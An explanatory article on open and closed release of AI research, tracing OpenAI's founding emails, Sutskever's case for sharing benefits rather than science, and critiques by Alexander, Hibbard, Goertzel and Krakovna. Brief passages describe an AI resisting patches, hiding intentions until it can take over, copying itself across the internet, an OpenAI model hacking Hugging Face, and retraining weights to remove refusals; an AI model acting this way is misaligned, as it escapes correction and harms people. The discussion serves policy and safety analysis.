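# Open and closed release of AI research: sharing the science, sharing the benefits, and OpenAI's reasons for closing

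## What an AI lab can share, and what OpenAI said at its founding

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) research is how much of its work a developer shares with outsiders. Some developers publish their findings, give away their software and let anyone download their finished models. Others keep most of that private and sell access to models they run on their own computers. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which practice is safer and which spreads the benefits of AI more widely.

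OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, stands out in this disagreement partly because of its name. Its founders launched it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told his co-founders by email that the "open" in the name meant sharing the fruits of AI and did not require sharing the science. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles correspondence made public through OpenAI's blog and a lawsuit between two of the founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

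Sutskever was distinguishing sharing methods from sharing benefits. A lab shares its methods when it gives others the knowledge, code or model they need to build or run a system themselves. It can also keep those to itself and share only the benefits the system produces, such as services, discoveries or profits.

### The things a lab can release

A hypothetical lab has built a language model called Heron, which answers questions and writes software. The staff first collected a huge amount of text, the training data. They wrote code that ran this text through a neural network and adjusted billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until the network predicted text well. Anyone with the weights and a fairly short program to run them has a working copy of Heron. The staff then trained Heron to refuse dangerous requests and tested whether it reliably refused them.

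The lab now has at least seven things that it can share or withhold.

| What the lab releases | What an outsider can do | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, in papers or blog posts | Learn how the staff built Heron and try to build something like it | Heron itself, and the data and computers for a rival |
| Code | Repeat the lab's training steps, or reuse its tools elsewhere | The numbers that the training produced |
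| Training data | Check what went into Heron, or train another model on it | A working model |
| Weights | Run Heron privately, retrain it, remove its safeguards, pass on copies | The means to rebuild Heron from scratch |
| API access | Build products that send requests to Heron, on the lab's terms | Any copy of Heron |
| Safety methods | Apply the lab's tests and safeguards to other models, or look for holes in them | Heron's abilities |
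| Plans and goals | Criticise the lab's intentions, or prepare for its next model | Anything technical |

Much of the argument about safety depends on the difference between API access and weights. An API (application programming interface) lets an outsider's program send requests over the internet to Heron, which runs on the lab's computers. The lab can screen each request and answer, keep a record, and close the account of a customer who seems to be planning a cyberattack. An outsider who has downloaded the weights can run Heron on their own computer without the lab seeing their requests. They can also retrain Heron on harmful examples until it stops refusing harmful requests.

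The lab also cannot undo the release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but determined people can still find or keep copies, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Many honest users want this independence from the developer. A hospital could run Heron without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of a minority language could adapt Heron to it. Few of them could train their own model, since the leading ones cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

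Having a model's weights also helps scientists. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed model as a hidden procedure in which one or more models and various filters may act on the input text before the user sees any output. If Heron is closed, a researcher who gets a strange answer cannot tell whether Heron or a filter produced it. With the weights, the researcher can see the full set of probabilities that Heron calculates for any input.

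*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the options on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (the public can use the model only through something like a website), API, downloadable, and fully open. Unlike the other levels, staged release concerns timing. The developer releases smaller or weaker versions first and watches for harm before releasing the rest. An engineer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed a related sequence for a single system: publish research papers first, then offer an API, and release the weights only once people understand the safety questions better. Publishing a paper and releasing weights are both irreversible, but this order delays the release of the weights.

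A lab can be open about some things and closed about others, which a single line from open to closed doesn't show. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made this point in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), where he called openness "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions", meaning a list of separate scores. Heron's lab might publish the weights and the safety tests, keep the training data secret, and tell nobody what it plans to build next. Whether such a lab is open depends on which of these items is meant. Bostrom also pointed out that even the most open labs of the time could have gone much further, for instance by putting webcams and microphones in their offices so that outsiders could follow the meetings.

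### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call any model that people can download "open source". For most such models, "open-weight" is more accurate, because the developer has released the weights but withheld the training data or the training code.

The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the usual definition of open source software since 1998, asks for considerably more in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. For Heron to qualify, the lab would have to let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. The lab would have to release the weights and the complete code for preparing the data, training Heron and running it, and describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It could withhold data that it cannot share if it explained where that data came from and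 how the staff selected and processed it. It would also have to tell readers where to find or buy the rest.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to that last allowance in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024). He argued that a neural network's training data is its source code, because the data is how the model gets programmed, so a definition of open source that lets developers withhold data makes no sense. But he granted that the Initiative had a point about fields where developers cannot legally share their data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists the data rule as contested and reserves the label "fully open source" for models that come with their training data.

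An outsider who wants to run, adapt or misuse Heron needs only the weights, so the dispute over data has little bearing on how dangerous a release is. Someone who wants to know why Heron behaves as it does may also need the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They could do this because Ai2 had released the full dataset and saved versions of the model from different points in training.

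Models in late 2026 fall all along this range. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus released its weights and code under a permissive licence, used only public datasets, and identify each one (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between, since Nvidia releases much of their training data but not all. Anyone can download Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but its licence requires businesses that sell access to it to get a separate agreement once they pass a threshold of $20 million. Lambert does not count licences with such conditions as open source, and notes that courts have tested few of them.

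### The field that OpenAI entered

In 2015 nothing like Heron existed. Researchers were excited about deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns from examples, so programmers don't have to write a rule for every case. It had produced outstanding results in recognising images and speech and in translating text, but little that resembled general intelligence.

Large companies did much of this research and shared a good deal of it. Bostrom observed that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted papers online, sometimes with the code. In January 2015 Facebook gave away a set of deep-learning modules for Torch, a free software library that academics and companies already used. The Next Web's *Facebook open-sources its deep-learning AI tools* (2015) reported Facebook's claim that the modules ran much faster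 than Torch's standard ones. Google did the same on 9 November with TensorFlow, its software for building and training neural networks. According to Dean and Monga's *TensorFlow* (2015), its predecessor, DistBelief, had been an internal Google system since 2011.

This was a change for Google. Wired (2015) reported that the company had usually described its data-centre software only after moving on to something newer, and then in research papers without the code. In its announcement of *TensorFlow*, Google said it wanted people to exchange ideas "through working code rather than just research papers".

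This generosity had limits, which illustrate Bostrom's point. According to *Google Open-Sourcing TensorFlow Shows AI's Future Is Data*, the entrepreneur Lukas Biewald thought Google could give away the software because the real value lay in its data, which it kept. Andrej Karpathy, a Stanford doctoral student who had just joined OpenAI, told Fan (2015) in *Inside OpenAI* that TensorFlow and Torch were "tiny specks" of the companies' research, tools that help others do research rather than results they can build on. Karpathy had a new employer to promote, but also conceded that the industrial labs had a good record of publishing results. So in 2015 findings were fairly open, some code was open, and data was mostly closed.

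### The launch post

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, during the field's main annual conference in Montreal. Its co-chairs were Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. The funders had committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

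In OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), Brockman and Sutskever argued that AI might one day match people at virtually every intellectual task, though nobody could tell when. They thought that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, and that a nonprofit could do this because it had no shareholders to satisfy.

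The technology they had in mind is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. OpenAI later defined it in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Some people who worried about AGI also worried about a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger, which would leave little time to correct mistakes. Karpathy told Fan that evolution got from chimpanzees to humans very quickly by its own standards, so AI at the level of a chimpanzee might already be alarming. He also reassured Fan that progress in AI had so far come in quick small steps, never in one sudden breakthrough.

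The post said briefly that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, would share any patents with the world, and would collaborate freely with other institutions. This covers findings and code in the table above. Brockman and Sutskever wrote nothing about training data or trained models. Encouraging individual researchers to publish is also weaker than a rule that the organisation will release what it makes. The post was an announcement rather than a legal document like OpenAI's certificate of incorporation.

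The founders' hope, as it appears on OpenAI's website today, is that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published one day after the launch, ends the same sentence with "as is possible safely". The blogger Scott Alexander was already quoting the shorter version that month in his essay *Should AI Be Open*, judging by the Future of Life Institute's copy. A journalist is unlikely to have added "safely" by accident, so OpenAI probably edited the sentence within days.

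The press coverage gave a stronger impression than the post supports. Fortune (2015) reported on launch day that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. Altman said much the same in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which a commenter quotes in the online discussion *OpenAI charter*: "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone."

### What the founders had planned in private

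Altman had been more guarded with Musk. In May 2015 he had suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. He filled in the details on 24 June, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide, and Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. He proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't" rather than the release of everything. Musk replied "Agree on all" that evening.

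By 20 November Altman had proposed a procedure for release. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders by majority vote, so founders would hold three of the five seats. Release would thus have been the default, with the board's consent needed only for dangerous work. Altman did not say who would decide whether work was dangerous enough to go to the board. Musk replied within two hours, objecting to the lab's ties to Y Combinator and to the plan to pay staff partly in Y Combinator stock. He did not comment on the release rule.

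None of this appeared in the launch post. On 8 December Musk and Altman traded drafts of its opening. Musk wanted to get it right because he saw the announcement mainly as a way to attract talent. Both drafts referred to disseminating "AI technology as broadly as possible", and neither mentioned the board. In the published version, AI should be broadly distributed, and the word "technology" is gone. The change may only be polishing, but the new wording could equally describe a lab that shares benefits or one that shares methods.

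These emails are good evidence of what Altman proposed and Musk accepted, since both men wrote them before they had anything to dispute. They do not show that the consent rule entered the bylaws. The opposing sides in a lawsuit chose which emails to disclose, so other exchanges about release may exist.

The founders soon disclosed their reservations. When asked that December what OpenAI would do with an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence, Karpathy told Fan that the staff were "not obligated to share everything" and that in this sense the name was "a misnomer", although they would share by default. In January 2016 the team answered questions on the discussion site Reddit, and Futurism published a selection. Sutskever explained the "Open" there much as he had in his email. Brockman said that benefiting humanity was the one fixed goal and that everything else, including openness,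 was a tactic. He could imagine rare exceptions to openness, such as writing proprietary code for a company as part of an important collaboration, and said that safety would take priority over openness if the two could not be reconciled.

OpenAI eventually published something close to Altman's November plan on its website. On an undated "About" page from when it had a staff of 60, it promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but said it expected in the long term to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

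## The argument that publishing becomes dangerous as AI nears

Sutskever wrote his email because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's rival AI laboratory DeepMind, had challenged Musk over open-source AI. Hassabis had seen interviews in which Musk, Altman and others praised it. On 2 January 2016 he told Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and that there were good arguments for thinking it "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open*, published two weeks earlier, for the more obvious arguments, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

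Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever replied 48 minutes later. He summarised the essay as arguing that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He wrote that as AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought everyone should benefit from AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", even though sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

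OpenAI (2024) first published the exchange in March 2024, in a blog post answering Musk's lawsuit. The body of the post quoted the lines about becoming less open and not sharing the science. It left out the sentence about a hard takeoff, which was Sutskever's reason, and the clause about recruitment. Hassabis's name is blacked out in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* but appears in a copy from the 2026 trial, which the newsletter Internal Tech Emails printed in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). The trial copy's timestamps show that everything from Hassabis's message to Musk's "Yup" was sent within an hour. A jury found for OpenAI in May 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

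Sutskever made three claims: publishing will become dangerous, the public should get the benefits rather than the science, and openness helps with hiring in the meantime. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others. This section covers only the claim about danger, for which Sutskever took his reasoning from Alexander.

### Alexander's essay

Alexander began with an invented history of the atomic bomb. In 1920, a group of rich and thoughtful people worry that the first country to get the bomb will rule the world. They pay physicists to find a design that needs no uranium, and the physicists find one that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine. But a small mistake in assembly blows up half the planet. The group mails the instructions to every household so that no country can have a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

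The danger doesn't depend on anyone being malicious. Levy had asked OpenAI's founders in his interview whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil", and Alexander thought this was the wrong worry. He wrote that if anybody could control the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), that would already be better than we had any right to expect.

He imagined a race between two other people. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Since skipping the tests saves time, Dr. Amoral wins if neither has a head start. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give her a large lead. But if she publishes her designs before she has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and turn the AI on, so the least careful person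 in the world decides when everyone is exposed to the risk.

One of Alexander's two reasons for thinking that carelessness would be so dangerous was that AI would be hard to control. Google Maps has a simple job and millions of daily testers, yet it still occasionally directs somebody off a cliff. Google can patch it, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist the patch, as people would resist aliens who claimed to have created them and wanted to correct their values.

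Alexander's other reason was the possibility of a hard takeoff. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but humans then took only tens of thousands of years to develop nuclear weapons. He suspected that researchers might need only a few basic principles to build an AI as clever as a cow, and that reaching human intelligence and beyond might then be a matter of simulating more neurons. An AI could be at the level of a cow on 1 January and building a ring around the sun on 1 February, leaving nobody time to check whether the safeguards that worked at the cow level still worked.

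He conceded that OpenAI's plan made most sense if progress were slow. People would then have many AIs of similar strength and could adjust them until they behaved as intended, and the main question would be who owned them. But he thought the plan's benefit in that case was too small to justify its risk if progress were fast.

### What Sutskever's version assumes

Sutskever's conclusion needs five premises:

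1. AI may go through a hard takeoff.
2. Safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI.
3. If labs publish everything, someone unscrupulous with enough hardware can build the unsafe kind.
4. Withholding the science would stop that person, or delay them for long enough to matter.
5. The labs that withhold it are more careful than the people they are keeping it from.

He stated the first three but not the last two. The conclusion doesn't follow without them, because secrecy doesn't improve safety if others will soon make the same discoveries, or if whoever gets the head start is just as reckless as the rest.

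He also made the takeoff conditional, writing "if a hard takeoff occurs", and did not say how likely he thought it was. Even a small chance of human extinction could justify a good deal of secrecy, provided the secrecy worked.

### How fast AI might improve

Readers of Alexander's essay objected to a petition for transparency in AI that Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin had helped start. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied that a hard takeoff was unlikely because of the computing it would need. He expected the first human-level AI to require computers that only a few institutions could afford. Whoever built it first would already be using those computers fairly efficiently, leaving little room for a sudden jump in either hardware or efficiency. An AI would also need knowledge, which it could only gain by interacting with the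 world over time.

Hibbard also answered Alexander's idea of simply adding neurons. In mammals, larger brains have more connections per neuron, which keeps the number of steps between any two neurons at about 2.6 across a ten-thousand-fold range of brain volume. If AI works like a mammal's brain, each added neuron needs more wiring than the last. Hibbard offered this only as a possibility, and it is the weakest part of his case, because AI need not share the brain's constraints.

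He was right about the computing. OpenAI says its staff worked out in early 2017 that AGI would need vast amounts of computing and billions of dollars a year. Making neural networks bigger did work, much as Alexander had guessed, but developers have had to pay for each tenfold increase in size.

Progress since then has been fast, but it has not resembled Alexander's January and February. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that in March 2024 its model Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that would take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that would take a person 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase, but people had two years to study and adjust a series of intermediate models.

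The same document contains the best reason to keep worrying, which is that AI already does much of the work of building AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. In one experiment, Anthropic asked Claude agents to work on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

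If AI took over the remaining steps, it could design its own successor, which would design another. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement and says it has not happened and is not inevitable. A shortage of chips or electricity might slow it, which is close to what Hibbard argued. So the past ten years are evidence against a leap straight from cow-level intelligence to superintelligence, but much weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do all of the research.

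### What publishing gives away

Sutskever's views on computing in early 2016 help explain why he thought publishing was so dangerous. Seven weeks after his reply about Hassabis, he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He wrote that large computer clusters were well worth having but "play a less important role". A single paper could give a reckless builder the missing ideas, but the builder could do little with them if computing power were the main constraint.

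Alexander has since revised his objection for this reason. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he explained that he and other early critics had "assumed AI would take the form of algorithms that could simply leak". Anyone who obtained such an algorithm could have become a leading lab. Today, he wrote, someone who downloads a model can use it but not improve upon it. This is a little too strong, since people can retrain a downloaded model for particular jobs, including harmful ones, as he pointed out. But they usually lack the computing power to train a stronger successor. He now describes himself as neutral on open weights.

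The cost of computing rules out a lone hobbyist, but a rich company or a government could still have the "overwhelming" hardware that Sutskever specified. According to *Latest open artifacts (#23)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), training a strong model still takes hundreds of millions to billions of dollars in total. More companies are doing it anyway, although many observers had expected only a few to survive.

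Hibbard thought that governments could easily detect such a builder and shut the project down, because a project of that size uses so many resources and interacts so much with the world. But detection only helps if a government wants to stop the project, and Hibbard was relying on his petition to create overwhelming public opposition to secret AI. A project run by a government itself would be even harder to stop.

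Sutskever's premise also concerns "everything", but a lab can publish some things and withhold others. In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) considered different kinds of release separately. She wanted labs to share papers and data, because research depends on them and an outsider would struggle to reconstruct a working system from them. Even with the paper, researchers often fail to reproduce a neural network's results, which depend heavily on settings and on the computers used. But she called releasing all the code needed to run an AGI "extremely unsafe", because anyone with enough computing power could start it and it might be impossible to stop it from copying itself across the internet.

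As a compromise on code, she suggested that a lab could publish the objective function, which scores how well the system is doing, and withhold the code that makes the system good at scoring highly. The public could then check what the AI was aiming at without learning how to build it. This would work less well for a language model like Heron, because much of its training consists of predicting text, and people could not work out from that alone which requests it will refuse.

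Krakovna's confidence in papers may also need another look as AI gets better at research. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results given its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. CORE-Bench doesn't test the harder task of rebuilding the code from the paper alone. But the obstacle Krakovna relied on was largely the tedium of getting things to run, and AI is good at that.

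### How long secrets last

Ben Goertzel, who worked on the open-source AI project OpenCog and had written the petition's article with Hibbard and others, doubted that secrecy would last. In *Transparent AGI* (2016), on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben, he accepted that there was a reasonable case for secrecy if AGI depended on one simple trick and a trustworthy group had found it. But he expected AGI to combine many components over years of gradual work, and he expected the design to leak before it was finished, because companies often lose staff to each other and are bad at keeping secrets for that long. He didn't think a government laboratory would do much better, given the number of spies.

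Companies certainly fear leaks. Musk's AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The lawsuit is therefore evidence that companies worry about leaks, but not that one occurred.

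A competitor can also learn from a closed model by using it. Under questioning at the 2026 trial, Musk said that xAI had used OpenAI to train its own models, and called it standard practice to "use other AIs to validate your AI" (Reuters, *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI*, 2026). Competitors may also find the same ideas independently, since they employ similar people to work on similar problems.

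The distance between labs reflects all of these routes, though it is hard to say how much each contributes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Alexander puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones, and says the gap has been steady for several years. The closed labs have kept these leads while withholding their weights, so secrecy has put them months ahead at most, and some of that lead would presumably exist without it.

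In a hard takeoff, where AI improves very rapidly, a lead of a few months could be decisive. If an AI can go from cow-level intelligence to superintelligence in one month, a lab that is six months ahead will get there alone, but it will have only those six months to make its AI safe. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that getting the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. Secrecy to protect a lead mostly affects which lab gets there first, and this improves safety only if that lab is more careful than the next one.

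### Whether secretive labs are more careful

It is hard to dispute that unsafe AI is easier to build, since whoever skips the safety work has less to do. People disagree about how much easier it is. If safety takes an extra month, a lab with a modest lead can do the work and stay ahead, but if Lifland is right, the work takes too long for any lab to do that.

Goertzel thought that openness could make the difference smaller. Many kinds of people would look at an open project, and they would not share one company's commercial blind spots. A small, careful group that wanted to do things differently could copy the shared code and perfect it separately, while still benefiting from everyone else's work. His example was Linux, the free operating system, which large companies had failed to beat. Volunteers did make Linux reliable, but they did it by fixing faults after people ran into them, and Alexander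 feared an AI that wouldn't let anyone fix it.

Hibbard asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good is good. He compared AI to the Volkswagen scandal, in which trade secrecy let the company claim that its emissions software did one thing while it did another. In his email, Sutskever contrasted "someone unscrupulous" with "we," but he gave Musk no reason to think that the "we" would stay scrupulous once the technology was worth a great deal of money.

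Some closed labs have since given up part of their lead to be more careful. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on how carefully developers train, test and hold back their models. His company had just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's aims match what people want). He called this a substantial delay in such a close race.

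Some evidence points the other way. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (July 2026) lists an OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, among the events that had made the debate over open models more urgent. That same month, technology companies published a letter supporting open weights, which OpenAI later signed. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

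The signatories had commercial interests in the matter, but the warning is fair. A lab may keep its methods secret because it is careful or because it wants to sell them, and outsiders can't tell which. Alexander, who had wanted Dr. Good to keep her designs to herself, now writes that nobody, including the big companies, knows how to align AI. If he is right, closed and open labs may differ in how careful they are, but neither can yet solve the problem.

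### Many AIs to check a bad one

OpenAI's founders, by contrast, argued for making AI widely available. In the interview with Levy that Alexander quotes, Musk said that the choice was between many AIs and a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman thought many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as most people are good and can together contain the few who are not. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a bad actor controlled it.

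Brockman gave the same argument in March 2016, when a fact-checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI wanted sophisticated AI in as many hands as possible. He proposed to answer that if many agents had "about the same capabilities", they could keep any one bad actor in check, though he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. In the same set of responses, he wrote that OpenAI might later decide not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved both statements.

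These two positions are in tension. The AIs can only check one another if they are about equally strong, and publishing helps keep them so. A lab that stops publishing when its AI becomes dangerous stops helping other labs keep up just when their AIs would be most useful as a check. OpenAI would then have to hope that other labs caught up on their own.

Alexander replied that the founders had assumed AI would progress slowly and remain under human control. In a hard takeoff, he argued, little time would pass between the first useful AI and the point when nobody "had" the AIs at all, so distributing them widely would achieve nothing. If people could not control their AIs, having more of them would not help. He also considered the ways one company might come to dominate AI, and thought none was nearly as bad as extinction.

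Hibbard doubted that even slow progress would produce many AIs of equal ability. He expected the first human-level systems to need so much computing that only a few would exist. Their owners could use them to make money and spend it on more intelligence, leaving latecomers further behind. He has been half right so far, because only rich organisations can train a leading model, but the gap of a few months that Amodei describes between US companies suggests that none of them is far ahead. The founders therefore have the comparable AIs they hoped for, at least for now. Alexander's point about control still stands, since AIs that nobody can direct have no particular reason to protect us from one another.

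### Gradual progress and the missing threshold

If AI improves gradually, people can correct their mistakes. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a forum post attacking the company for publishing its results and competing with DeepMind, concedes that smooth progress past the human level might leave "plenty of time" for this. In that case, the danger from publishing comes mostly from people who misuse AI, and it grows in steps that others can see.

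Alexander relies on this in his 2026 essay. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and he expects governments to panic and act as soon as someone dies in an AI-assisted attack. He therefore sees little point in campaigning for a ban on open weights before then. Closed models are also about six months ahead of open ones, so their developers could use that time to warn of what open models will soon be able to do.

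He made an exception for an AI that tries to take over, since a clever one would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He also admitted that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that a small attack might not come before a large one. He didn't address the further problem that a ban imposed after a warning would come too late for the copies people had already downloaded.

Sutskever's plan to share now and close later also requires some warning that AI is near. He wrote only that OpenAI should become less open "as we get closer to building AI", without saying how to judge how close it was. In Alexander's version of a hard takeoff, the most important discoveries are the few basic principles behind the cow-level AI, and a lab following Sutskever's plan might well have published those already. In a gradual takeoff, the lab would have time to notice the danger, but the argument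 for closing would be weaker. The plan works best if AI improves suddenly after clear signs that it is about to, and if the last steps depend on unpublished ideas.

Sutskever also did not say who would decide, or mention Altman's November plan to require the board's consent. Alexander had ended his essay hoping that OpenAI's leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Krakovna suggested that the leading companies agree on guidelines for what to share in the short and long term, but thought compliance would be difficult to verify. Without a threshold or a named person to apply it, a lab could invoke Sutskever's argument whenever it wanted to stop publishing, and outsiders would have no way to show that it was too soon.

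## What it means to share benefits but not methods

In March 2016 a fact-checker at Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. In his draft reply, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he allowed that OpenAI might withhold research but said it would always give away "all the benefits of all of our research". He wanted those benefits to go to the world "rather than any one institution".

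Brockman promised more than Sutskever had, because a company that gives away all the benefits has nothing left to keep or sell. Sutskever wrote that everyone should benefit from AI, and a company could achieve that by doing everyone some good while keeping most of the gains.

Whether a lab has kept either promise depends on what counts as a benefit and what as a method. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what people would still have if the lab behind Heron, the hypothetical language model, closed. Someone with the weights would still have Heron, while someone who had used it through a website would have only their old answers.

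But some benefits would outlast the lab. If Heron had helped discover a drug and the lab had published the formula, chemists could keep making the drug. The word "benefits" covers at least four different things, which differ in how easily the lab can take them back.

| Benefit | What Heron's lab might give | If the lab changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a product | A free chatbot, or an API at a price | Access ends |
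| Discoveries | A published proof or drug formula | Everyone keeps what it has published |
| Money | Grants, dividends or shares | People keep past payments, but new ones may stop |
| A say in how the system is used | Votes on Heron's rules, or seats on the board that sets them | Depends on who can change the rules |

The table includes a say in how Heron is used because whoever has one helps decide who gets everything else. Heron doesn't produce a say the way it produces answers, and neither Sutskever nor Brockman mentioned one in these emails.

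### Where the distinction blurs

OpenAI can share the benefits of a chatbot without sharing its methods, but it decides how much free users get. When it answered Musk's lawsuit in March 2024, it pointed out that hundreds of millions of people used its free version every day. None of them needed to know how to build it. But every answer uses computing power, so OpenAI can give away only a limited amount. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman admitted that the company could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted, and had to limit their use and run its systems slowly.

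It is unclear whether selling access to a model through a paid API counts as sharing its benefits. One of OpenAI's examples from 2024 was Digital Green, which was building on OpenAI's models to give farmers in Kenya and India advice at a hundredth of the usual cost. If that figure is right, the farmers gain a great deal even though somebody pays OpenAI. But customers of any business expect to gain from what they buy. If sales count as sharing, the promise requires OpenAI to do no more than an ordinary company does, but if they don't, much of what OpenAI does today has nothing to do with the promise. It seems fairest to count whatever buyers gain beyond what they pay, so OpenAI's prices matter a lot.

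Downloadable weights are both a product and a method. A hospital that downloads Heron may want only the product, but it also gets the means to alter Heron, and the lab can't take either back. So a lab has to share some of its methods if it wants to give people access that it can't later withdraw.

OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 are the clearest example of sharing a benefit without the method. In October it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem about how hard it is to find even approximately the best solution to many puzzles, but it kept the model that found the proof inside the company. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the result. OpenAI also released a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify, so mathematicians don't have to trust OpenAI or its model. They can build on the proof indefinitely, but OpenAI chose the problem,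 and they can't give the model their own next question.

Some discoveries are themselves methods for building AI. If Heron found a much cheaper way to train neural networks, publishing it would help others build a rival. A lab that kept its methods secret for safety would have to keep this one secret too, however useful it was. Such cases will become more common as AI does more AI research.

OpenAI has also shared its methods with one company, Microsoft. Under their 2019 partnership, Microsoft received extensive rights over OpenAI's work in exchange for costly computing power, according to Fortune (2025), and it will keep access to the technology until 2032. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of OpenAI's critics that includes a former employee, points out that those rights once excluded AGI but no longer do. Sharing technology with one large company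 is much less risky than sharing it with everybody, so the deal is compatible with Sutskever's worry about unscrupulous builders. But Microsoft got access because it could pay, and a university with equally careful staff could not have made the same deal.

### The case for putting benefits first

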